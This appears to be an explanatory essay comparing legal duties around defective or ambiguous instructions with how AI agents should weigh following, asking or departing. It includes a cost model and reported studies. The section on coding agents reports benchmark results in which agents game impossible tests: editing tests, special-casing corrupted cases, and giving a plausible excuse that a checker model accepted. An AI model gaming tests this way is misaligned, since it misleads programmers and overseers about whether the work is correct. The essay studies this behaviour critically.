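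MTH could therefore have lost in the United States too. Its best argument there would have been that E.ON required J101, which gave an exact number, much as the federal government told Balfour Beatty to match foundations of a known thickness. The Robin Rigg result depended a good deal on the contract's wording. But even without the clauses about minimum requirements, English law would have favoured E.ON, whereas an American contractor would have had a much better chance.

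### Coding agents with contradictory tests

Programmers often give a coding agent both a written description of what the software should do and a set of tests, which are short programs that check whether it does so. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied what agents do when the two disagree. It took 103 self-contained problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software projects from another benchmark, SWE-bench, and used a language model to corrupt the tests. In the "one-off" version of each task, one test requires a wrong answer, for example that 7 is not a prime number. The "conflicting" version includes both the wrong test and the correct one, so the tests also contradict each other.

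No solution that follows the description can pass the tests, so the pass rate measures how often an agent disobeyed the description. To check this for the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues discarded any corrupted test that either the known correct fix or the unfixed code could pass.

In the main runs the agents knew which instruction came first. The prompt told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the documented behaviour. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks they passed anyway at these rates:

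| Model | One-off SWE-bench tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 76% |

GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. The two sets differ in difficulty, and by default the agents had tools for exploring and editing files only on SWE-bench.

Claude models mostly passed by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. Some wrote code that recognised the corrupted test and returned the answer it required. Others counted calls so that the same question could get two different answers. GPT-5 once created an object that the software treated as equal to any text.

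The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. The loosest was to follow the specification and pass all tests, without ranking the two, which is the shop owner's situation. With that prompt, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 each passed more than 85% of the tasks. With the prompt to stop and explain, GPT-5 passed 1% and o3 passed 33%. Both stayed above 85% when the researchers deleted "pass all tests" from the loosest prompt, so these agents treated the tests as the goal even without being told to pass them.

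The benchmark calls every pass "cheating", but the word fits less well under the loosest prompt. An agent told to satisfy both the description and the tests has some excuse for trying, but none for failing to mention that the code it hands over gives a wrong answer.

Agents also behaved differently when they were allowed to stop. In the main runs, they kept receiving reports of failed tests and had to continue for a fixed number of turns, despite the instruction to stop. Zhong and colleagues then let them end the run by submitting a phrase that called for human intervention. GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. With this option, performance on the original, uncorrupted tasks dropped relatively little.

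Some agents argued that the conflicting instructions could be reconciled. One task was to stop a database setting from using outdated option names, but the corrupted test required the outdated name to take precedence when both the old and new names were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the outdated name precedence and justified this as "backward compatibility". A second model checking for cheating accepted the explanation, even though the code defeated the purpose of the task.

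### Tests of newer models

Newer models do better in some conditions. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and told them at the start that changing the source code alone could not satisfy the tests. None of the models edited a protected test in 46 baseline runs.

The models differed in how often they escalated the problem to a human. When the instructions left open how to finish, Fable escalated in all 13 runs, Gemini in 4 of 8 and Sol in 2 of 12. When wording adapted from the original benchmark told them to stop if they found a flawed test, none escalated in any baseline run. The samples are tiny, and the main measure counts only edits to tests, so it would miss an agent that left the tests alone and wrote the wrong answer into the software. Because Zhang announced the contradiction, the experiment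 can't show whether the models would have noticed it themselves.

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, tested exactly that. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the description, the code and the corrupted tests, and asked whether the tests were compatible with the description. Even with a majority vote over five attempts, it found no conflict in 39.8% of the corrupted SWE-bench tasks. Biyani and Dvijotham then had one agent translate the description into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, without seeing the tests, while another translated the tests. Lean then checked for a proof that no program *f* could satisfy both translations:

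$$\neg \exists f.\ \mathrm{Spec}(f) \land \mathrm{Test}(f)$$

With the same model, this method wrongly cleared only 8.1% of the corrupted tasks but reached no conclusion on another 34.9%, and it cost about $0.26 per task. It raised false alarms on 6.0% of the uncorrupted tasks, compared with 2.3% for the simple vote. On 22 real conflicts from recent GitHub projects, it identified nine, wrongly cleared one and reached no conclusion on twelve.

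These results also qualify the original benchmark. Biyani and Dvijotham found that in 51 of the 349 SWE-bench tasks, the corrupted test concerns behaviour that the description never mentions. For instance, one description is about stacking matrices, while the corrupted test requires a wrong answer to a matrix multiplication. An agent that passes this test has produced bad software, but it hasn't disobeyed the description.

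Agents' tendency to put tests first probably comes partly from training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, in coding environments that rewarded gaming the tests. Its rate of cheating on the impossible LiveCodeBench problems rose from 3% to 38%. Models that had first learned a set of principles, including a rule never to game an evaluation, still learned to cheat. An agent that puts tests first may therefore be repeating what earned reward in training, whatever its current principal wants.

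### Inferring a priority

An agent needs to rank two instructions only if no single action satisfies both. MTH lost largely because one action would have satisfied both requirements. Here, the owner's formula requires an order of 2,800 units and the limit is 800, so the agent must either choose between them or ask.

The English preference for results is a reasonable guide to what the owner wants. People usually choose a method for the sake of a result, and an owner probably cares about weekly sales multiplied by days only as a way to get a suitable amount of stock. But sometimes people care about the method itself. The Navy wanted its hospital conduits overhead even though underground was better. An agent would be wrong to override such a choice to reach a result more cheaply.

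The coding experiments show how an agent can misapply this preference. Tests only check the result, but an agent that ranks results above methods might mistake passing them for the required result and follow the tests over the description. The programmer wants software that recognises 7 as a prime number, and an agent that knows 7 is prime can tell which instruction is wrong. Similarly, the purchasing agent can detect the unit error, which is a better reason to suspect the formula than the fact that it is a method.

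The agent still can't be certain, because the owner might have written the four-week limit years ago for a smaller shop and forgotten about it. But once the agent has compared 2,800 with 800, it knows it must break at least one of the instructions. MTH had no such warning about δ. Even if the agent is right to put the limit first, that only narrows the order to between 0 and 800 units. To get to 400, it has to use what the owner said about how long the goods keep.

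## Defective and unclear instructions, and the duty to speak up

Whether someone has to pay for following a bad instruction often depends on whether they knew, or should have known, that it was wrong. The trial judge in the wind farm case decided that MT Højgaard had not been negligent, and even DNV had overlooked the mistake in its own standard. A clerk who multiplies 200 by 14, and so orders fourteen weeks' supply of something that keeps for two, is also working from bad instructions but has much less excuse, because the clerk could easily have noticed the problem.

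A latent defect is a fault that a competent reader would not notice with ordinary care. Suppose a shop owner writes to an AI agent, "We sell 400 a week. Order two weeks' worth." The shop sells only 200 a week, and the owner copied the 400 from the wrong line of a report that the agent can't open. Nothing about the instruction looks odd, so the agent orders 800 units, and 400 of them spoil, at a loss of $4,000.

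A patent defect is one that a competent reader would notice, whether or not the particular agent did. The original formula has a patent defect if the agent knows how long the goods keep, because the calculation is trivial and the answer is absurd. The model that Biyani and Dvijotham tested missed many corrupted software tests, but the defect is still patent if a competent programmer would have seen the conflict.

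An agent that actually knows of a defect can't plead ignorance, even if ordinary care didn't require it to look for the defect. If it writes in its log that "weekly" should probably be "daily", then orders 2,800 units anyway, it has found a patent defect and kept quiet. It can also know about a latent defect. In the 400-a-week example, it might have processed the till receipts for another job and seen that the shop sells only 200.

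All these instructions have one plain meaning, which is wrong, whereas an unclear instruction has several reasonable meanings. "Order 20 cases" is unclear if the supplier packs the product in cases of 20 and cases of 40, because it could mean 400 units or 800. An agent that buys the larger cases has done what the owner asked, on a fair reading, but one that receives the formula and orders 400 has disobeyed, however sensibly. An ambiguity can also be latent. If the catalogue it has lists only the larger cases, the agent won't realise that it had a choice.

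### What a Texas contractor must disclose

Until recently these distinctions mattered little in Texas, because the contractor usually paid whether or not it could have noticed the fault. The law firm Bradley's *Out with Lonergan, In with Spearin* (2022) traces the rule to *Lonergan v. San Antonio Loan & Trust* (1907). A building had collapsed because of a defect in plans drawn by the owner's architect, and the Texas Supreme Court held that the contractor had to rebuild it. The court reaffirmed the rule in 2012. Bradley counts 36 states and the District of Columbia as following Spearin's case at least in part.

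Texas changed course on September 1, 2021, when *Responsibility for Defects in Plans and Specifications*, a new chapter of its Business and Commerce Code, took effect. Its core provision, § 59.051, has three subsections.

Subsection (a) frees the contractor from responsibility for the consequences of design defects, unless the design came from the contractor or its own subcontractors, suppliers or consultants. It also forbids the contractor to guarantee that the customer's design is adequate, and another section voids any waiver of the chapter. This protection is firmer than the federal rule, which the Army could have displaced with a clear enough warning on its hangar drawings. In Texas, the Canadian builder who guaranteed a weathertight roof would have a decent argument that he couldn't validly guarantee the customer's specifications.

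In return, subsection (b) requires the contractor to disclose a defect in writing to whoever hired it, within a reasonable time of learning of the defect. The duty covers defects that the contractor discovers, before or during construction, and those that it should have discovered "using ordinary diligence". Under the chapter's definition, the second group consists of defects a contractor would observe while reasonably preparing its bid or doing its job under normal circumstances. The contractor doesn't have to hire an engineer or another specialist to look for them.

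The subsection is awkwardly drafted. It refers to a "known defect" that the contractor reasonably should have discovered, and it requires the contractor to report the defect within a reasonable time of learning about it, which is impossible if the contractor never learned about it. A contractor could therefore argue that only actual knowledge counts. Bradley reads the duty as covering both known defects and those that ordinary diligence would have revealed. That seems right, because otherwise the definition of ordinary diligence would serve no purpose.

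Under subsection (c), a contractor who keeps quiet about such a defect may have to pay for consequences that "result from the failure to disclose". This most naturally means that the contractor pays for the loss its silence caused, which can be less than the loss the defect caused. If a clerk first notices the unit error after the supplier has dispatched 2,800 units, keeping quiet adds nothing to the loss, since the supplier doesn't accept returns. Silence can add to the loss once the next order is due under the same formula.

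The chapter applies only to construction and repair of buildings and other improvements to land, so it doesn't cover a lettuce order, but its logic transfers easily to a human clerk. If the owner gave the wrong sales figure and the clerk had no way to tell, the owner bears the $4,000. If the clerk reports the unit error in writing and the owner replies "order it anyway", the owner bears the $24,000. If the clerk says nothing, whether from tact or inattention, the clerk may owe the $24,000, assuming the owner would have listened.

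Subsection (b) also provides that a contractor discloses a defect as a contractor, not as a licensed engineer or architect. Without this rule, contractors might keep quiet for fear that criticising a design would make them responsible for it. The chapter's protection doesn't cover the part of a contract under which the contractor agrees to supply a licensed engineer's signed and sealed work, if that work goes into the plans. So a contractor can safely report that a beam looks too thin, but takes on a professional's responsibilities if its engineer designs the replacement.

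The exceptions are large. The chapter doesn't protect a contractor who was responsible for the defective part under a design-build contract. It also doesn't apply to "critical infrastructure", which includes refineries, power stations, pipelines, ports, commercial airports and large animal feeding operations. Contractors on those projects presumably still work under the 1907 rule, so the 2012 case, which was about a pipeline, would probably be decided the same way today.

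### Asking before bidding

Companies that bid for US government contracts have a narrower duty, which is to ask about glaring ambiguities. If a specification has two reasonable meanings, courts normally accept the contractor's, because the government chose the words. But a bidder that didn't ask about a glaring ambiguity bears the cost of having guessed wrong. Without this rule, a company could notice the problem, base its bid on the cheaper reading, win the job and then charge extra for the more expensive one. Rivals that had priced in the more expensive reading would lose to a bid that wasn't lower once the extra charge was added.

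Courts require bidders to speak up only about obvious problems. A bidder who read the document reasonably isn't penalized for failing to ask about a subtle ambiguity, even if a more suspicious reader would have asked. Courts treat design faults similarly, which is why the mistake about the lifting points didn't count against the contractor in the helicopter hangar case.

Asking also helps only if the customer knows the right answer. If Balfour Beatty had asked about the conflicting foundation thicknesses, GSA might have confirmed 24 inches, and the company would still have underpriced the slab.

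In *Travelers Casualty and Surety of America v. The United States*, a US Court of Federal Claims judgment, Wolski (2006) describes a unit error very like the shop owner's. Landscape Pavers was building turn lanes for a government vegetable laboratory in Charleston, South Carolina. The drawings specified 175 pounds of asphalt per square foot for the top layer, but the state highway department wanted 175 pounds per square *yard*. A square yard contains nine square feet, so the drawings called for nine times as much asphalt as the department wanted. Landscape Pavers calculated that the top layer would be 15.75 inches thick, more than twice the combined thickness of the two asphalt layers under it.

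The company questioned the figure in two letters in September 2000, and the construction manager confirmed the correct amount in October. According to a site log from July, the layer was about two inches thick, so the crew seems to have ignored the drawings, as any sensible paver would have, before anyone corrected them.

The lanes also had a problem that was harder to classify. Landscape Pavers complained that its drawings gave no cross-slope (the sideways tilt of a road) for the two lanes in the median. It had followed the ground's existing slope, relying on notes in the state's permit. The engineers replied that state standards required a slope of about 2%. The government ordered the company to remove and replace the lanes, and the company sued over the cost.

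On the company's account, the instruction on asphalt weight was clear but wrong, and the instruction on slope was unclear. The company's letters about the slope date from September, after the lanes had been built and the general contractor's quality manager had rejected them. An answer in July could have changed how the crew built the lanes, but by September it could only affect who paid to rebuild them.

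### When a warning is not enough

Texas contractors meet their duty to speak up by disclosing a defect in writing. In England, a subcontractor called JMH voiced its doubts about a design several times and still had to pay part of the damages.

English judges disagreed for years about whether a builder must warn of faults in someone else's design. According to the law firm CMS, Judge John Newey held at least twice in the mid-1980s that a builder must. Judge Peter Bowsher found no such duty on the facts of a 1988 case, and Newey returned to his view in 1992. The Court of Appeal considered the issue in *Plant Construction v Clive Adams Associates*, decided in December 1999.

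Ford hired Plant to install two engine mounts at a research centre in Essex. Plant subcontracted the work below ground to JMH, including the temporary props to hold up the roof during the work. A contractor normally designs its own temporary works, but Ford's representative told JMH which design to use, and the trial judge held that a change to the subcontract obliged JMH to follow his instructions. The design was negligent. The props failed and the roof collapsed, but nobody was injured.

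JMH had followed a method that the customer's side prescribed and had told Plant it was worried. The trial judge accepted that JMH wasn't responsible for the design, but held it liable for 20% of the recoverable damages because it hadn't done enough to warn Plant. Plant and its consulting engineer bore most of the responsibility.

The Court of Appeal agreed that JMH had a duty to warn. A builder promises, usually without writing it down, to work with the skill and care of an ordinarily competent contractor. The court thought there was an "overwhelming case" that, when an experienced builder is working to an obviously dangerous design, this promise includes warning the client of the dangers the builder perceives. According to a later article by CMS, JMH should have objected more insistently and, as a last resort, refused to carry out the work. Building Law Monthly's *Sub-contractors, Inadequate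 Work Programmes and the Duty to Warn* concludes that a subcontractor who lets himself be overruled against his better judgement may be liable for not arguing hard enough.

"Hard enough" is a vague standard. It could be made more precise by asking whether a louder protest would have saved the roof, a question the Court of Appeal sent back to the trial judge. Building Law Monthly's *Causation and Concurrent Cause* reports that the judge refused to decide it by asking whether the roof would have stood but for JMH's failure. He held it was enough that the failure was one of two causes working together. This is tough on the subcontractor because it weakens the obvious defence that Ford would have ignored any protest. The Texas wording, which ties liability to what results from the silence, seems to leave more room for that defence.

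The Court of Appeal expressly left open whether a builder must warn when he isn't aware of the danger, or when the defect isn't dangerous. So *Plant* doesn't establish that an English clerk must warn an owner about fourteen weeks of lettuce. CMS advises contractors to warn in writing about every design defect they know of, whether or not the law requires it.

Later judges have refused to extend the duty to warn to cover work that somebody else will do. In *Aurum Investments v Avonforce* (2000), a subcontractor underpinned a basement without telling the main contractor that the main contractor's excavation would need sideways support. The judge thought a duty to warn would be unreasonable, because the subcontractor didn't know how the main contractor planned to dig and knew that an apparently competent engineer was advising. CMS Law-Now's *Professional negligence permanent v temporary works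 and an engineer's duty to warn* (2015) describes a similar refusal over a new basement for a flat in north London, where the structural engineers had visited the site and stressed to the contractor that it must follow their design. JMH was in a worse position than the subcontractor or the engineers, because it was putting up the dangerous props itself.

Buying too much lettuce risks only the owner's money, and an owner who has read a clear warning is entitled to waste that money. If the same formula set the dose of a medicine, a warning would do much less to justify going ahead, because the person approving it would be accepting a risk on someone else's behalf.

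### Instructions with several meanings

In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), the leading case on unclear orders, a merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius and added that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them get a suitable ship. They shipped about 400 tons, and he refused it. He had some reason to, since the shipment was below 450 tons, but the order could mean either a single cargo of roughly 500 tons or a total that the agents could send in parts. The House of Lords held that the agents had properly carried out the order.

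In the UK Supreme Court judgment *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, Leggatt (2023) stated the current English form of the rule that an agent who honestly and reasonably understands an instruction in a particular sense, and acts on it, does not break the contract. The principal bears any loss from the misunderstanding. American courts adopted the rule in the nineteenth century. In *Kinnear v. Powell*, a New York dispute about a cargo for Bombay and Calcutta, the court said the agents would not have been liable if the disputed phrase had appeared in the principal's letters of instruction. The rule does not protect an agent who introduced the loose wording himself.

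An agent's reading of an instruction must be reasonable as well as honest. In an 1830 case, *Bertram v Godfray*, an agent had agreed to sell stock when the price was "85 or over". He thought he could wait for a higher price once it reached 85. The court held that the instruction required him to sell at 85. He may have meant well, since a higher price would have benefited his principal.

The sugar agents had some excuse for not asking their principal, because letters took weeks. By 1983 that excuse had mostly gone. Robert Goff, an appeal judge whom Leggatt quotes, pointed to "the facilities of modern communications" and said that where an ambiguity is "patent on the face of the document", an agent may well have to clarify it before acting, if time permits. An AI agent can send a question in a second, so whether it has time to ask depends almost entirely on how quickly the owner replies.

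If the owner says "order 20 cases" and the agent's catalogue shows only cases of 40, the rule protects the agent when it buys 800 units, and the owner bears the $4,000. An agent that can see both sizes should ask the owner which one to order. If the owner is asleep and the supplier stops taking orders in ten minutes, the agent may choose whichever reading seems more reasonable.

An instruction can be unclear even when every word is plain, if a mistake makes its details inconsistent. In *Hilton v Westminster Bank* (1926), a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque, giving the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque he meant to stop. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have realised he might have made a mistake, and asked him. The House of Lords found no breach on the facts, but did not question that the bank owed its customer care of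 this kind.

An agent given only the formula has nothing to check it against. If the owner adds "never hold more than four weeks' stock", the agent can see that the two instructions conflict, and it should ask about the conflict even if it knows nothing about how long lettuce keeps.

### A clear order to a bank

In 2018 fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband that their savings were at risk and had to go into "safe accounts". Mrs Philipp visited a Barclays branch twice and told the bank to send £400,000, and then £300,000, to companies in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays telephoned her each time, and she confirmed that she had made the request and wanted to go ahead. The couple lost the money, which was most of their life savings. She sued the bank, arguing that it had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and should not have paid.

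The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in 2023, though it let her continue with a separate claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money. Leggatt reasoned that a supplier's duty to take care applies only where the contract leaves some choice in how to do the work. A bank must therefore take care when it chooses a method of transfer or interprets an unclear order. If the order is valid and clear, the bank has to pay and is not responsible for judging whether the payment is wise.

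American courts apply a similar discretion test to construction contracts, but they use it to decide whether the customer has promised that a method will work. Leggatt used his to decide whether there was anything for the supplier to be careful about. Under either test, a customer who leaves nothing to the supplier's judgement usually bears the loss.

Mrs Philipp's lawyers argued that she had not "really intended" the payments, since she meant to protect her money. Leggatt answered that an intention based on a false belief is still a real intention. His distinction means the stock order could be either of two cases, though the agent receives the same sentence in both. If the owner meant to type "daily sales" and typed "weekly" by accident, the instruction misstates what he intended, as the telegram did. If he sincerely believes that weekly sales times days is the right formula, he intended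 exactly what he wrote and is closer to Mrs Philipp.

Banks must make inquiries when they have reason to doubt that an order is the customer's. The usual case is a company director who tells the bank to pay out the company's money for his own benefit. His authority to sign for the company doesn't include authority to steal from it, so if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect him, it must check with the company before it pays. The same can apply if the bank has reason to think a customer lacks the mental capacity to manage her affairs. An order for 2,800 units from an unfamiliar email address would raise this kind of doubt, but the owner's own formula does not.

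The rule covers individuals who let somebody else operate their account, such as a joint account holder, so Leggatt called the criticism that it protects only companies misplaced. Companies' protection is also limited, because if fraudsters deceive an honest finance clerk who has authority to make payments, the clerk's order is as valid as Mrs Philipp's.

Leggatt left one possible exception undecided. In *Ryan v Bank of New South Wales* (1978), the Australian judge McGarvie imagined a carrier who is told to leave goods on a factory's loading platform and arrives to find the factory on fire. Nobody would expect him to obey. McGarvie concluded that a bank should not carry out an order if a reasonable banker would realise that the customer, knowing what the bank knows, wouldn't want it carried out. Leggatt pointed out that this test only helps when the bank knows something that the customer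 doesn't. Mrs Philipp already knew the size of the payments, where they were going and that she had never dealt with the recipients.

An owner who types "order 2,800 units" is in much the same position as Mrs Philipp. The agent knows how much the shop sells and how long the goods keep, but so does he. An owner who gives the agent a formula is in a different position, because the agent works out the figure of 2,800 and he has never seen it. He could have done the multiplication himself, but McGarvie's test concerns what the customer is aware of, not what she could have worked out. If English courts adopted that test, he would have an argument that Mrs Philipp lacked.

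An agent that refuses a doubtful order also takes a risk. Barclays' terms allowed it to decline a payment that it reasonably thought was connected to fraud. The bank relied on that term when Mrs Philipp tried to send another £250,000 after the police had alerted it. Leggatt stressed that the term did not oblige Barclays to refuse. Without it, Mrs Philipp could potentially have sued if the refusal had cost her money. In *Westpac v MAP*, a 2011 New Zealand case, a bank refused to pay because it believed that paying would assist a breach of trust. The court held that even a reasonable belief was no defence, because the bank couldn't show any actual wrongdoing.

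*Plant* and *Philipp* therefore differ on refusal. JMH should have refused as a last resort, while a bank that refuses a clear order normally breaks its contract. Physical danger explains part of the difference. The rest probably comes from what each customer was buying. A builder sells skill, which includes warning about an obviously dangerous design. A bank sells prompt payment and handles too many payments to consider the merits of each one. A purchasing agent that an owner sets up only to place orders looks more like the bank, while one that a software firm sells as a stock manager looks more like the builder.

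Nothing in *Philipp* stops an agent from asking before it acts, as Barclays did. But as Leggatt describes the calls, the bank only asked Mrs Philipp to confirm what she had already requested. If an agent asked the shop owner only "Confirm order?", he would likewise say yes without noticing his mistake. He is more likely to notice it if the agent writes, "Your formula gives 2,800 units, which is fourteen weeks' supply, but the goods keep for only two weeks. Did you mean 400?"

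Leggatt thought that Parliament, not the courts, should decide whether banks ought to reimburse victims of this kind of fraud. Parliament had just provided for a scheme to reimburse some domestic payments, with the sending and receiving institutions splitting the loss equally by default. The scheme would not have helped Mrs Philipp because her payments went abroad, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023). Such a scheme can make a bank pay even when it did exactly what the customer told it to do.

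Without a scheme like that, the loss depends on the type of fault and on how the person doing the work responds to it:

| Type of fault | What the person doing the work must do | Who bears the loss if they do it | Who bears the loss if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent defect in the customer's design (Texas) | Nothing beyond ordinary diligence, unless they happen to find it | Customer | Contractor may be liable, if ordinary diligence would have revealed the defect |
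| Patent or known defect in the customer's design (Texas) | Disclose it in writing within a reasonable time | Customer | Contractor may be liable for what the silence caused |
| Obviously dangerous design that an experienced builder recognises (England) | Warn insistently and, as a last resort, refuse the work | Those responsible for the design | Shared; JMH's part was 20% |
| Latent ambiguity (agency law) | Act on an honest and reasonable reading | Principal | Agent |
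| Patent ambiguity (agency law) | Ask first, if time permits | Principal | Agent, if asking was the reasonable course |
| Patent ambiguity in a US government contract | Ask before bidding | Government, if the work goes beyond what its answer described | Contractor |
| Clear and valid payment order that looks unwise (English banking law) | Pay promptly | Customer | Bank, for loss caused by refusal or delay |
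| Payment order that may not be the customer's own (English banking law) | Check with the customer before paying | Customer, if she authorised it | Bank, if she did not |

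## Choosing whether to follow, ask, depart or decline

A contractor usually has a duty to warn once it notices a defect or should have noticed it. An AI agent often only suspects a defect, and every question takes some of the owner's time. The agent needs a way to decide how much suspicion justifies a question, and whether it should ever act on a suspicion without asking.

A small model makes the trade-off easier to see. It is only an illustration, with invented figures. Let

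- *p* be the chance that the instruction is defective,
- *L* the loss from following a defective instruction,
- *D* the loss from departing from a sound one,
- *R* the loss that remains if the agent departs from a defective one,
- *c* the cost of asking, and
- *e* the chance that the principal wrongly confirms a defective instruction.

The expected costs are then

$$\text{follow: } pL \qquad \text{ask: } c + peL \qquad \text{depart: } (1-p)D + pR$$

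In the stock order, suppose the agent is 90% sure that the formula is wrong. The other 10% is the chance that the owner is stockpiling on purpose, perhaps because he has promised 2,400 units to a festival. Letting the festival down would cost him $15,000. Following a defective formula loses $24,000. Departing means ordering 400 units, which is the right number if the formula is wrong, so *R* is zero. Asking costs $20 of the owner's time, and there is a 5% chance that he confirms a defective formula without thinking.

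On these figures, following costs $21,600 on average, departing costs $1,500 and asking costs $1,100. Asking is better than following whenever *c* + *peL* is less than *pL*, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{(1-e)L}$$

Here that is 20/22,800, or about 0.09%, so an agent that can only follow or ask should ask if it thinks there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the formula is wrong.

| Chance of a defect | Follow | Ask | Depart |
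|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $24 | $21 | $14,985 |
| 10% | $2,400 | $140 | $13,500 |
| 50% | $12,000 | $620 | $7,500 |
| 90% | $21,600 | $1,100 | $1,500 |
| 99% | $23,760 | $1,208 | $150 |

The case for asking rather than departing is much weaker when the agent is nearly sure. Departing becomes cheaper once *p* passes about 92.5%, or, with *p* at 90%, if the owner wrongly confirms more than about 6.9% of defects. The model probably understates the cost of departing, though, because *D* covers only the one order, and an owner whose agent quietly rewrites orders has to start checking all of them. The model also understates the cost of asking, because it assumes that a question never leads the owner to change a sound instruction. If "Did you mean 400?" led a stockpiling owner to cut his order 5% of the time, that would add $75 to the cost of asking.

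*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest published rule to this model, for agents based on language models. The value of a question is the expected result of the best decision after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best decision now. The agent asks only if that value exceeds the cost to the user. In the stock order, the best decision without asking is to depart, at an expected cost of $1,500. If the agent asks, wrong confirmations still have an expected cost of $1,080. The question is therefore worth $420 and costs $20, so the agent should ask.

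Many agents instead ask whenever their confidence drops below a fixed level, which ignores the stakes. If the worst possible loss were $40 instead of $24,000, the threshold for asking would rise from 0.09% to 53%. Dong and colleagues compared a rule that accounts for stakes with fixed confidence levels, using a mix of animal-guessing games worth 1 point and medical diagnoses worth 10. When the penalty for asking was small, their rule scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed level.

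### The cost of too many questions

A threshold of 0.09% is so low that the agent may ask more questions than the owner will read carefully. Suppose one instruction in a thousand contains a $24,000 mistake and the agent can't tell which. Each instruction then has a 0.1% chance of being defective, which is above the threshold, so the agent asks about all of them. A thousand questions cost the owner $20,000 and save him $22,800 on average, but only if he reads the thousandth as carefully as the first. If he mistakenly confirms more than one in six of the defective instructions, the questions cost more than they save.

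Constant interruptions also make the important questions more expensive. If they raise *e* to 50%, asking about the stock order costs $10,820 instead of $1,100. Even a trivial question that raises *e* by a tenth of a percentage point, just before the agent asks about the formula, adds $21.60 to the expected loss, which doubles the cost of the trivial question. Frequent questions can also raise *c*, since each one interrupts whatever else the owner is doing.

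There is good evidence that *e* can be far above 5%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, blocking about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

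That would put *e* at 86%, but the figure doesn't apply directly to the stock order. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and each request was for approval of a single command, with no explanation of why it might be a mistake. When the same agent presents whole plans for approval, users reject 39% of them, which suggests that they do read some requests. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

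Doctors have a similar problem with software that issues reminders about vaccines and tests. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The amount of work made no detectable difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders didn't fade over time. The data can't prove that the extra reminders caused the drop, and ignoring a reminder is sometimes right. Still, an agent that has asked about the formula and received a considered answer should probably record that answer and not ask again next month.

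An agent should also skip questions whose answers would not change what it does. The benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) values each hidden fact by the regret that not knowing it can cause, and includes control facts that leave the best plan unchanged. If the agent would order 400 units whichever day the festival starts, it has no reason to ask about the date.

### Unanswered questions and partial orders

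Suppose the owner is on a plane and the supplier stops taking orders in an hour. If he certainly can't answer, the agent has to compare following with departing, and departing is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{D}{D + L - R}$$

which is about 38% here. If there is some chance that he will answer in time, sending the question is worth $20 as long as that chance is above about 5%, because the agent can still fall back on ordering 400.

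The agent could also decline, which means ordering nothing. The shop would then have nothing to sell for two weeks and would lose $2,000, at a profit of $5 a unit. If the owner was stockpiling, it would also lose the festival's $15,000, so declining costs $3,500 on average. An agent that asks and waits for an answer that never comes also orders nothing, and has spent $20 on asking.

Declining is worse than departing here only because the agent knows the right order. Often an agent can tell that an instruction is wrong without knowing what should replace it. If the agent's own choice of quantity would typically waste $3,000, departing would cost $4,200 and declining would be cheaper. The case for declining is stronger when the instruction is a formula for a medicine, because a wrong correction could be as dangerous as the original mistake.

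The agent should probably split the stock order. The shop needs 400 units whether or not the owner is stockpiling, so the agent can order those now and ask about the other 2,400. If he answers, this costs about the same as an ordinary question, plus perhaps a second delivery charge. If he doesn't, it costs $1,520, compared with $3,520 for asking and waiting. Splitting works only when the two readings of the instruction have some part in common. It doesn't help an agent that is unsure whether to delete a customer database, because under one reading it should delete nothing.

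The value of asking also depends on whether the owner can undo a mistake. If the supplier accepted cancellations for a small fee, the agent could place the order, report it and let the owner correct it. On the figures above, that would be cheaper than asking if cancelling cost less than about $23, assuming he would read the report anyway and notice the mistake just as often. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into an assistant, which calculated that asking often had no advantage when users could easily correct it afterwards. On household planning tasks without such corrections, a model trained to ask clarifying questions met 44% of users' preferences. The assistant met 56–59% and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than always asking. The users were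 simulated by another language model, so the test couldn't measure how much the questions would annoy real people.

The shop's supplier doesn't accept returns, so a question is useful only before the order goes out. Longer tasks have many points after which a question comes too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks and then supplied it at different stages of the work. They reasoned that late information can help only with steps the agent hasn't yet committed to. In one set of tasks with an unclear goal, agents that learned the goal after a tenth of the work succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. That fell to 50% if they learned it after 30% of the work and to 39% after 70%, compared with 40% if they never learned it. Information about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway. The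 samples were small, but the pattern makes sense, since an agent can replace a wrong number more easily than redo a report on the wrong subject.

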